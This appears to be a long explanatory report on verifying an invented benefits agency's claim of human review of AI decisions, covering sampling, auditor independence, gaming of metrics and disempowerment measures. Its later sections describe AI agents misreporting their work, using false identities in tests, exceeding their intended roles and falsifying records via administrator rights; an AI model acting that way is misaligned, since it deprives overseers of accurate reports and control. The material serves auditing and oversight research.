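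Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator inside a company could in principle watch how its staff approve the actions of AI agents, which few outsiders can do. But a promise to admit evaluators doesn't settle which records they may read, whom they may question or what they may publish. Until those terms are public, the pledges aren't evidence for any particular review rate.

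### Confidentiality

Organisations have good reasons to withhold some information from outsiders. The agency's files contain bank statements and medical details, and knowing its routing rule could help someone commit fraud. AI developers also need to keep trade secrets and security weaknesses confidential. Illinois therefore allows developers to make auditors work on the premises and to restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials.

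Such limits are manageable for someone reading a policy document, but they could make reconciliation impossible, because nobody can match 100,000 log entries against 104,000 letters and payments by eye. A practical compromise is to let the auditor run her own matching program on a computer at the agency and take away only the totals and the claim numbers that failed to match. She needs to choose the program and test it there. If the agency's staff run it for her, she is again relying on an extract from the agency.

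METR's work shows that on-site access can support serious analysis if the company provides enough computing power. OpenAI raised METR's usage limits tenfold over the three visits, but it could have declined. That is a reason to agree before the audit starts on the equipment, the working time and a right to return.

### Limits on monitoring staff

The caseworkers also have a claim to privacy. An audit of the 90% figure can turn into surveillance of them, even though they did not publish the figure and have the least power in the agency. Data protection law covers information about them too, and their consent is a weak safeguard because employees may not feel free to refuse something their employer has arranged.

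This objection is strong against continuous screen recording, keystroke logging and webcams. It is weaker against the checks the auditor used, because the claim is about a team and she can test it with team totals. In the invented agency, the 20 observation sessions took about 400 minutes, or 0.2% of the month's review time.

The agency and the auditor should agree in writing on which staff data she may use, when she will delete it and who will never see it, especially the caseworkers' managers. They should consult staff representatives first. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them, but that notice covers the system, not an audit of the people who check its output.

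They also need a rule for what happens if the auditor discovers misconduct, such as a caseworker sharing her password. Complete secrecy would leave claimants exposed, but if every lapse led to discipline, staff would not speak honestly to the auditor. The auditor could report the security problem immediately without naming the caseworker, and identify someone only if there is a serious risk to claimants. The EDPS checklist similarly says that failures of oversight should trigger "systemic reviews, not scapegoating".

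An agency may also cite staff privacy when it mainly wants to avoid an embarrassing result. If it refuses to release even anonymous team totals, privacy is probably not the real obstacle, and the auditor should record the refusal in her report.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the agency for her next contract has a reason to go easy on it. Illinois bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and doesn't let payment depend on the audit's results. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor, so she may lose next year's work over a harsh report, even if this year's fee is safe.

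Refusing payment doesn't make an investigator fully independent. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It also depends on companies to give it access. METR writes in a footnote that it knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Readers know that the pressure was towards a less critical report, but they can't tell what a less dependent investigator would have written.

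A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter argued that if companies won't grant this access voluntarily, lawmakers should consider requiring it for serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to conduct or at least review such investigations.

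METR's account also contains the best argument for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's staff explained the data, answered questions during a busy period and twice supplied more than they had first agreed to. A company under legal compulsion might deliver only what the order listed. But a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop when the findings become uncomfortable. A legal right to the basic records, combined with voluntary cooperation, would be safer than either alone.

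A national audit office, or another authority with its own budget, is the obvious choice to audit a public body such as the benefits agency. If the agency has to hire an auditor itself, it can make her less dependent on it by paying a fixed fee under a contract of several years that it can't end because of her findings. The contract should also let her publish an unfavourable result and list the records she asked for but did not get.

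## Combining the evidence into a verified review rate

The earlier checks on the invented agency used different groups of cases, such as 400 logged reviews for the staff records and 200 claims for the observer, so the auditor can't simply combine their results. To replace the published 90% with a verified rate, she runs the main checks on a single random sample of decisions.

### The audit in order

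| Step | If the step fails or a record is missing |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the claim, policy, period and decision rule. | Write them from the published sentence, and date them before asking for data. |
| 2. Get complete records directly from whoever keeps them. | Report a lost record as a separate finding, and look for another record of the same events. |
| 3. List every decision that took effect, using payments and letters. | Without an outside list, the auditor can't support the claim. She may still be able to contradict it. |
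| 4. Draw decisions at random from that list. | If there are too few, draw more from the whole list. Never swap out an awkward case. |
| 5. Look for a logged review of each decision. | If there is none, search the queue and the document store before counting the decision as unreviewed. |
| 6. Check that the named caseworker was on duty. | Ask her and look for a sign-in. If nothing settles it, class the case as undecidable. |
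| 7. Check that she opened the claimant's evidence. | If the document store kept no record, report the result of step 6 as an upper limit. |
| 8. Compare the total with the staff's capacity. | If the total is too high, look for software that opens files by itself, or a minimum time that is too long. |
| 9. Plant errors to measure the catch rate. | If the agency refuses, report the catch rate as unknown and record the refusal. |
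| 10. Let the agency correct factual mistakes, then publish. | If it disputes some failures, recheck a random share of the passes just as thoroughly. |

Failures in the early steps matter most. Without an outside list of decisions, the auditor can't tell what her sample represents, but she loses only the catch rate if the agency refuses to allow planted errors.

### Drawing the sample

The sample has to come from the 104,000 decisions in the bank's and postal contractor's records. If the auditor drew it from the AI system's log, she could not select any of the 4,000 decisions missing from that log, however large the sample. In an equivalent example from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books won't reveal debts that the books leave out.

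SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, has long used samples like this. State agencies check a random sample of their own cases each year, and the federal government re-checks some of the sampled cases. The federal sampling rule, the eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, requires a list complete enough to give every case an equal or known chance of selection. States must sample denials, suspensions and terminations separately from households that receive benefits.

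Separate samples are useful because a problem may affect only one kind of outcome. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) explain in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that SNAP's payment error rate, which determines financial penalties, does not count eligible applicants whom a state wrongly refused. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) reports a national error rate of almost 44% for denials and terminations in 2024, though that rate also counts procedural mistakes.

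The invented agency's auditor sorts the 104,000 decisions by type of benefit and outcome. She takes the outcome from the letters and payments because the log may record it incorrectly. She then picks a random starting point among the first 260 decisions and takes every 260th decision from there, which gives her a sample of 400. Each group appears in the sample in roughly its true proportion. Of the 400 decisions, 100 refused, cut or stopped a benefit, and 300 granted or raised one.

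A proportional sample contains few cases from small groups, so she may want to draw extra cases from those groups and weight the results. Suppose she had drawn 200 refusals and cuts and 200 other decisions, and verified a review in 100 of the first group and 65 of the second. Refusals and cuts make up only a quarter of all decisions, so the correct rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 32.5%, or about 37%. Without weighting, the rate would be 165 of 400, or 41%, which is too high.

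She also needs cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Overrides make up less than 2% of this agency's decisions, and they are the cases where a caseworker is most likely to have done some work.

### How sample size sets the interval

For a simple random sample of *n* decisions and a measured share *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

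margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With a sample of 400 decisions and a share of 37%, the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points. It would be 9.5 points with 100 decisions and 2.4 with 1,600, so halving the margin takes a sample four times as large. The total number of decisions hardly affects the margin when the sample is such a small part of the total.

How many cases the auditor needs depends on how close the true rate is to the threshold. A sample of 400 is easily enough to distinguish 37% from the worksheet's 89.5%. If the true rate were 88%, she would need about 1,800 cases just to reduce the margin of error to 1.5 points, the gap between 88% and 89.5%.

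SNAP shows what can happen when a sample is too small for its purpose. From October 2027, many states will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of benefit costs, depending on their error rate. The middle error-rate bands are only two points wide, while the typical 95% interval is about 4.4 points wide, according to Bauer and Schanzenbach. Applying the new rules to the 2023 results, they estimate that Illinois would have been about equally likely to pay 10% or 15%.

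The interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* distinguishes this sampling risk from other risks, such as choosing a test that can't reveal the problem. If the document store doesn't record when caseworkers open saved copies of files, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

### Bounds for undecidable cases

Dropping undecidable cases from the sample is sound only if they resemble the rest, and they may not, because an agency may have lost the records that would embarrass it. AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, tells auditors to treat an item they can't test as a failure of the control. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) takes a similar approach to election audits. If officials can't find a sampled ballot, they count it as the ballot that would cast the most doubt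 on the reported result. The paper proves that this never makes the audit less strict than stated.

The auditor can report both extremes. Suppose the document store had lost one day's records, leaving 16 of the 400 decisions undecidable and only 141 verified. The lower figure is 141 ÷ 400, or 35%, and the upper is 157 ÷ 400, or 39%. Allowing for sampling error at both ends, the range is 31% to 44%.

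The lower figure should be the headline because a *verified* rate counts only reviews backed by evidence, so the agency gains nothing by losing records. The worksheet's test for "contradicted" still uses the upper end, 44%, which is far below 89.5%, so the auditor doesn't need to search further. An older PCAOB rule similarly excused auditors from examining missing items if counting them all as wrong would not change the conclusion.

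SNAP uses a milder adjustment. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, the eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance* adds 2(1 − *C*)*S* to its overpayment and underpayment rates, where *C* is the share completed and *S* is the standard error of the rate. With 90% completed and a standard error of one percentage point, that adds 0.2 percentage points, although errors in the missing 10% could raise the true rate by far more. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in an older report that such adjustments may understate the errors in uncompleted cases.

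### The agency's result

In the invented agency, the records are complete enough to settle all 400 cases.

| Test | Decisions that pass | Share of the 400 | Why the others fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains a review | 346 | 86.5% | The log marks 39 as unreviewed and lacks the other 15, which have no queue entry or opened file |
| The named caseworker was on duty | 311 | 78% | 35 reviews don't trace to a person at work |
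| The document store shows that the file was opened | 148 | 37% | 163 reviews have no opened file |

The verified review rate is 37%, with a 95% interval of 32% to 42%, compared with the reported 90%. If the auditor had sampled only logged reviews, she would have got about 43% (148 of 346), because the sample would have left out the decisions that nobody reviewed.

Under the worksheet's decision rule, the evidence contradicts the agency's claim. It also contradicts the weaker claim that a person confirmed 90% of decisions, since at most 78% (73% to 82%) had a confirmation that traces to a caseworker on duty.

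The single figure doesn't show that the rate differs by outcome. Caseworkers opened the file for 50 of the 100 decisions that refused, cut or stopped a benefit, but for only 98 of the other 300. The agency may be protecting claimants better from wrongful refusals than from awards that are too low.

A verified rate of 37% means about 38,500 reviews, which is within the capacity limit of 45,000 (43% of decisions). A rate of 60% would have exceeded that limit, and the auditor would have had to find out whether something other than the reviewers was opening the files.

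But 38,500 is more than the 30,000 reviews possible at six minutes each, so 37% is more likely to overstate than understate the rate of substantive review.

### Why the two figures stay separate

Reviewers caught 15% of the planted errors. Multiplying this by the verified rate gives 5.6%, which has no useful meaning as a measure of how often the safeguard works.

The verified rate estimates the share of decisions that a person examined. The catch rate estimates how often reviewers correct a wrong output that reaches them, whether or not they open the file. The 15% catch rate already includes claims that caseworkers confirmed without reading, so multiplying it by the 37% verified rate would count the unread files twice. The two rates also cover different periods, since the auditor planted the errors after the audited month.

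To estimate the share of all wrong outputs that reviewers correct, she would have to multiply the catch rate by the share of wrong outputs that reach a reviewer. That share may differ from the share of all decisions that reach a reviewer, because the routing rule determines which claims reviewers see.

It is more useful to check in the document store whether caseworkers opened the file for each of the 60 planted claims. Suppose they opened 29 of the files and made all nine catches there. They would have caught only 31% of the errors in the files they opened, so making them open every file would still leave most errors uncorrected. Ghanem likewise lists separate indicators for review time and for catching planted faults, so that a good result on one can't hide a failure on the other.

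### The statement of results

Zhao's worksheet ends with the verdict, the gaps in the records and what remains out of reach. Brandes also requires a record of a decision to state what it does not establish. The invented agency's auditor could publish this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | "Our staff review 90% of automated decisions", under review policy, version 1, for 20 working days. |
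| Verdict | Contradicted. |
| Verified review rate | 37% (95% interval 32% to 42%), from 400 of the 104,000 decisions that took effect. No case was undecidable. |
| Confirmed by a person | At most 78% (73% to 82%), from the same 400 decisions. |
| Catch rate | 15% (8% to 26%). In a later test, reviewers caught 9 of 60 planted errors. |
| Evidence | Bank and postal records, staff attendance, payroll and the document store's access log. The AI system wrote none of these. |
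| Faults in the log | It lacks 4,000 decisions. About 10% of its reviews do not trace to a person on duty. |
| Not established | Whether caseworkers read the files they opened, whether the agency complied with the law, and how it performed in other months. |
| Next steps | Let the workflow software record reviews, and find out why decisions bypass the log. |

A newspaper will probably quote one line of this, so the auditor should put the period and the interval in the same sentence as the 37%. The agency should do the same if it replaces the figure in its annual report.

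### When people are rewarded for the figure

SNAP's error rates became much less reliable once money depended on them. From 2004, the federal government paid states more than $220 million in bonuses for low or improved error rates and imposed almost $27 million in penalties. The states made the first check of their own cases. In a 2015 audit, the Office of Inspector General at the USDA, which runs SNAP, found that all eight states auditors visited had used consultants or review committees to reduce the errors their checkers found. In seven of them, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before the state hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%.

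Many of these checks could look like careful work. When checkers found that a household had received too much, they asked for extra payslips, hoping that averaging income over a longer period would shrink the error, or looked for expenses the household had never reported. They did not search as hard in cases that seemed correct, so the extra work could only lower the error rate. The programme's managers objected that the audit had not documented other possible causes of the sudden drops in the rate. The inspector general accepted that other factors may have contributed, but found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained the drops.

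According to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, the department admitted telling checkers to find a reason to drop a case from the sample if they could not make it "correct". It also admitted that a manager had pressured and intimidated staff who objected. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies for 2015, so USDA could not calculate a national rate for that year.

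The invented agency's verified rate would be even easier to distort, because opening a file takes only a few clicks. If managers earned a bonus for a rate above 80%, caseworkers could open every file and close it again. The verified rate would rise while the catch rate stayed near 15%, which is another reason to publish both. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends reading individual cases alongside any metrics.

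**Rotating checks** make the figure harder to game. Every quarter, the auditor repeats the random sample and the planted errors so that results stay comparable, then adds one test that she picks by lot after the period ends. She might ask caseworkers to explain recent decisions one quarter and examine their decision times the next. Because staff can't predict the extra test, their safest preparation is to actually read the files.

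It also helps if an outsider judges the cases. The inspector general asked SNAP to consider replacing the states' checks with federal or third-party ones, as an expert panel had recommended in 1987. Outside review of every sampled case is expensive, so SNAP currently re-checks a subsample and uses the difference between the two sets of findings to correct the state's figure. This correction can't fully repair the figure if staff have already removed bad cases from the sample, as in Virginia.

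The agency could also adopt the rule in USDA guidance that managers may discuss individual failures only after the checkers have filed their results. A regulator that attaches penalties to the rate should allow for chance differences between samples. SNAP's older penalty rule requires a 95% probability that a state's error rate exceeds the limit for at least the second year in a row. The new cost-sharing rule uses a single estimate, so a state can owe millions more because of the cases that happened to be sampled.

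## Which evidence holds if the AI systems cannot be trusted

The invented agency's verified review rate of 37% depends on the document store's record of opened files. The auditor trusted that record because the AI system did not write it. If the system could edit the record, or if managers had altered it before handing it over, she would need to know which of her findings were still valid.

### Carelessness, motive and misreporting

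A careless operator's errors don't change in response to an audit. If an overnight job closes expired claims as "reviewed", it will keep doing so during the audit, and the auditor can detect this with almost any separate record. She can even use the agency's own exports once she has checked that they are complete.

An operator who benefits from a high reported review rate can adapt to the audit. Managers who know that the auditor counts opened files can tell caseworkers to open every file. They can also coach staff before interviews and save the easy claims for the observer's visit. They have much less influence over a bank's ledger. To hide the shortage of review time from someone who checks salary payments, the invented agency would have to hire, or pretend to hire, another 30 caseworkers and pay them.

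An AI system can misreport without intending to deceive, and managers may then honestly believe the same false record as everyone else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared AI agents' reports on their work with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. Any summary leaves things out, but these left out more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Deliberate deception is also possible. AI agents have used false identities in official tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

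A system can also mislead a caseworker without writing anything false. If its summary lists the deposits in a claimant's account but omits the loan that explains them, the caseworker may decide the case without knowing about the loan, even though the timestamps and the observer's notes may all be accurate.

These situations can overlap. A manager who wanted proof of careful review could get a language model to write a plausible reason for each of the 90,000 confirmations. Written reasons are therefore weaker evidence than they were when someone had to spend time inventing them.

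### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the evidence that depends least on AI systems to the evidence that depends most.

| Evidence | Careless operator | Operator who wants a high figure | AI system that misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting reviewers at their desks | Holds | Holds if visits are unannounced | Holds |
| Watching reviews in person | Holds | Overstates care, because staff can perform | Holds for what staff do, but the file on the screen may be incomplete |
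| Face-to-face interviews | Holds, as far as people remember | Weak if managers coach staff | Holds for what staff know first-hand |
| Paper, bank and postal records, direct from their keepers | Holds | Holds | Holds for money moved and envelopes counted, but not for copied print lists |
| Payroll and rosters | Holds | Holds for pay, less well for hours spent on reviews | Holds unless the system can edit them |
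| Planted errors | Holds | Holds if managers can't identify the claims | Fails if the system can identify them |
| Sign-in and document-store logs | Holds if complete | Weak, because staff can open files without reading them | Fails if the system has administrator rights |
| Dashboards and model-written summaries | Repeat the log's mistakes | Fail | Fail |
| AI-assisted audits | Useful for finding leads | Only as good as the records supplied | Fail where the auditor's model has the same blind spots |

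A finding that depends on several records is no more reliable than the weakest of them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. If an auditor appointed by a regulator ran the audited company's own model on logs the audited system had reported about itself, the audit would therefore get a 0.

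The invented agency's 37% would probably score 1 on the evidence scale, because whoever runs the document store could alter its access log. The bank's records can't raise that score. The scale is only a proposal, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a 2 on one scale is not necessarily as strong as a 2 on another.

The evidence contradicts the agency's claim of substantive review in all three situations, although the 37% estimate may be unreliable in the third. Even if the auditor trusted no digital record inside the agency, she could count the 30 reviewers, confirm from the bank's salary records that the team was no larger in the audited month, and time competent reviews with a stopwatch. As in the outsider's rough capacity check, 30 people reviewing full-time could have completed at most 72,000 claims. That is 69% of the 104,000 decisions in the bank's and postal contractor's records, far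 below the 89.5% threshold. Any further decisions that produced no letter or payment would lower the rate again.

**The auditor's own AI tools.** An auditor with 100,000 log entries to read will be tempted to give them to an AI model. How much this helps depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If each misses a share *p* of errors, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then:

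share that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each system misses 10% of errors (*p* = 10%), two unrelated systems would both miss 1% of errors, while two perfectly correlated ones would both miss 10%, so the second would add nothing. For two systems from the same model family, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, rather than measure, that 90% of each one's misses have a shared cause. The second system would then catch only about a tenth of the errors that the first had missed. They cite a study in which the verdicts of nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, but those judges were scoring text, not auditing.

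AI models also overrate the evidence they examine. When Dai and colleagues had models examine the records of AI agents, the models overstated the share of evidence that was corroborated by 18 to 55 percentage points, because much of what they labeled corroborated came from the agent's own statements.

The auditor can still use AI to find suspicious cases, provided that a person then checks them against the original documents. Her model should come from a different company than the agency's, and if the agency won't disclose which model it uses, she should assume it is the same as hers. Reconciliation needs no AI, since a short program with fixed rules can match claim numbers. She should also check that her tools read whole files, because a digital fingerprint of half a file is valid but is evidence about only that half. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification provider that had to exclude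 82 web addresses from a register of 3,413 because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases the tool had stopped exactly at its size limit of about eight megabytes.

### Proposals to measure human disempowerment

Some researchers want figures like the verified review rate to help measure whether people are losing influence to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces the human work and judgment on which institutions now depend. People might keep formal authority but increasingly need AI to understand what they were approving. The paper proposes measuring this loss as it happens. Its economic measures include the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money they spend without supervision.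 It also suggests measures for culture and politics, and calls for indicators that would give early warning.

A verified review rate gives a minimum for the share of decisions made mainly by AI. In the invented agency, the AI system drafted every decision, and the auditor found no record of anyone opening the file for 63% of them. Unless the document store missed some openings, at least 63% of decisions were made mainly by AI. The true share is probably higher, because some caseworkers will have opened the file but still just followed the recommendation.

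Anthropic already publishes a related figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which was 26% as of August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that, under the company's definition, a person supervises this work and approves the output but doesn't have to understand it.

More AI use doesn't necessarily mean less human power, though. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, gives the example of people who have AI write all their code and may be glad of it. The post suggests adding interviews and sending overseers examples that they should flag, which is the same as the planted-error test. A reply warns that such tests focus on failures someone expected and can miss institutional ones, such as an office that notices a problem but does nothing for fear of liability.

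People's satisfaction with an AI system is also a poor guide to whether they are still making their own decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and an automated tool rated each conversation without data on what people did afterwards. Still, caseworkers who like the AI system may be slow to notice that they have stopped making decisions themselves.

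Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose counting who is needed for a decision. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle the outcome, and it is minimal if it needs every member to do so. On paper, a benefit refusal at the invented agency might need both the AI system and a caseworker. If caseworkers confirm whatever they see, the system alone is decisive in practice. The model cannot detect this from an organisational chart, so someone would have to verify the reviews before applying the model.

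Other proposals combine several measures into one score. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes an index of human influence over culture that includes the share of media distribution decisions made by people. Each country would set the weights to match its own priorities, which makes sense locally but would prevent direct comparison of scores between countries. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers broadly similar indicators.

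*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect a loss of control from open sources. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, it describes "institutional compromise", in which an organisation legitimately installs an AI agent that then goes beyond its intended role. It also concludes that operators can lose control without any evasion by the AI. As an agent proves useful, they check its work less critically and hand over authority they never meant to give. To detect this, an observer has to monitor how people respond to the agent. Few technical measures do that, but a verified review rate partly does.

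The 12 signs that Bollinger and colleagues list include procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which they rate as easy to monitor and of medium value. An outsider could use a public agency's budget to repeat the capacity check every year without asking the agency for anything. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their methods on a real case, because none has been confirmed, and that open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

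### What a repeated series could warn of

If the invented agency published a verified review rate every quarter, with the same definitions and an outside auditor, the series could show that human review was not keeping up with automation. For example, if the number of decisions doubled and the team stayed at 30 people, the most they could substantively review would fall from 43% of decisions to about 22%.

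The agency would need to keep its old results and compare each quarter with several earlier ones, because a slow decline could be too small to detect from one quarter to the next. With 400 sampled decisions a quarter and a rate near 37%, the margin of error on the change between two quarters is almost seven percentage points. A fall of two points a quarter would be within that margin at first and would probably show after a year, when it had reached eight points.

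For review rates to be comparable over time, the mix of cases also has to stay similar. Bodkin and colleagues tracked GitHub accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of code changes. In early 2024, people reviewed about 50% of these accounts' changes. The rate later dropped below 30% across all projects, but in a fixed group of active projects it was 40% in a typical quarter, so some of the decline came from changes in which projects the data covered. The agency could avoid this problem by publishing a separate rate for each type of claim.

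Oversight can become less adequate even if the review rate stays the same. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. If the agency let its system decide on disability benefits as well as rent, a 37% review rate might be less adequate than before. The paper, which is about AI companies, recommends reading several measures together. For example, it would be concerning if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work. The paper also suggests that companies report sensitive measures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. That might produce more honest figures, but the public could not check them.

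The series would be weak evidence of whether people could take control back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules. An agency might review none of its annual inflation adjustments and remain entirely under human control, because ministers set the formula and courts can overturn the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one. It also seems possible that caseworkers could read every file when nobody in the agency could still rewrite the rules the system applies.

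Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing this ability directly, by assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. The agency could switch the system off for one type of claim for a week and count the correct decisions its staff make. A verified review rate might stay at 37% for years while staff did worse on this test.

### Objections

**People may review faithfully while AI systems choose which cases and facts they see.** Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*, meaning that AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. Calculating the review rate over all decisions partly addresses this problem, because claims that the routing rule keeps from caseworkers then count as unreviewed. It doesn't account for facts missing from the cases people do review, such as those in a document that the system never requested.

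The agency could use a lottery outside the system's control to send 1% of claims, or 1,040 a month, to caseworkers who work without the system's summary or recommendation and get documents directly from the claimants. At six minutes each, these claims would take 104 hours, about one reviewer's monthly review time, plus the work of contacting people. Other caseworkers could decide the same claims from the system's files. If the two groups often reached different results, the files would probably be leaving something out. This comparison is separate from the review rate, so the point about agenda control remains a correct objection to treating that rate as a measure of human control.

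**The second writers are being automated too.** A bank may use AI to screen payments, and a postal contractor may let an AI agent manage its machines. Automation alone doesn't make their records worthless. A bank's ledger still has to agree with other banks' ledgers and with what customers see in their accounts, so people with money at stake have reason to challenge errors. But if the agency, its contractors and its auditor all come to depend on the same few AI models, records that look independent could share a fault.

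The auditor should therefore ask each year what software writes the second record and which accounts can change it. She can also have someone count a few trays of envelopes by hand. Physical checks like this may become less useful as letters move online and caseworkers work from home, because there are fewer envelopes to count and fewer people to see at desks. An agency that wants to stay auditable may have to keep some physical records that it no longer needs for its work.

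**An AI system that could corrupt every record would pose larger problems than a false review rate.** If it controlled the payroll, the bank and the post, it could take the agency's money. An audit of human review is no defence against such a system.

However, a system needs much less access to falsify a review rate. Administrator rights to one document store could be enough, and an agency might grant them just to save its staff some work. Corrupting every record consistently is much harder than corrupting one, because the system would have to predict which envelopes someone will count and which claimants the auditor will phone. If those checks disagree with all the digital records, the auditor should stop calculating percentages and report a security incident, by phone or in person, to someone who can disconnect the system.
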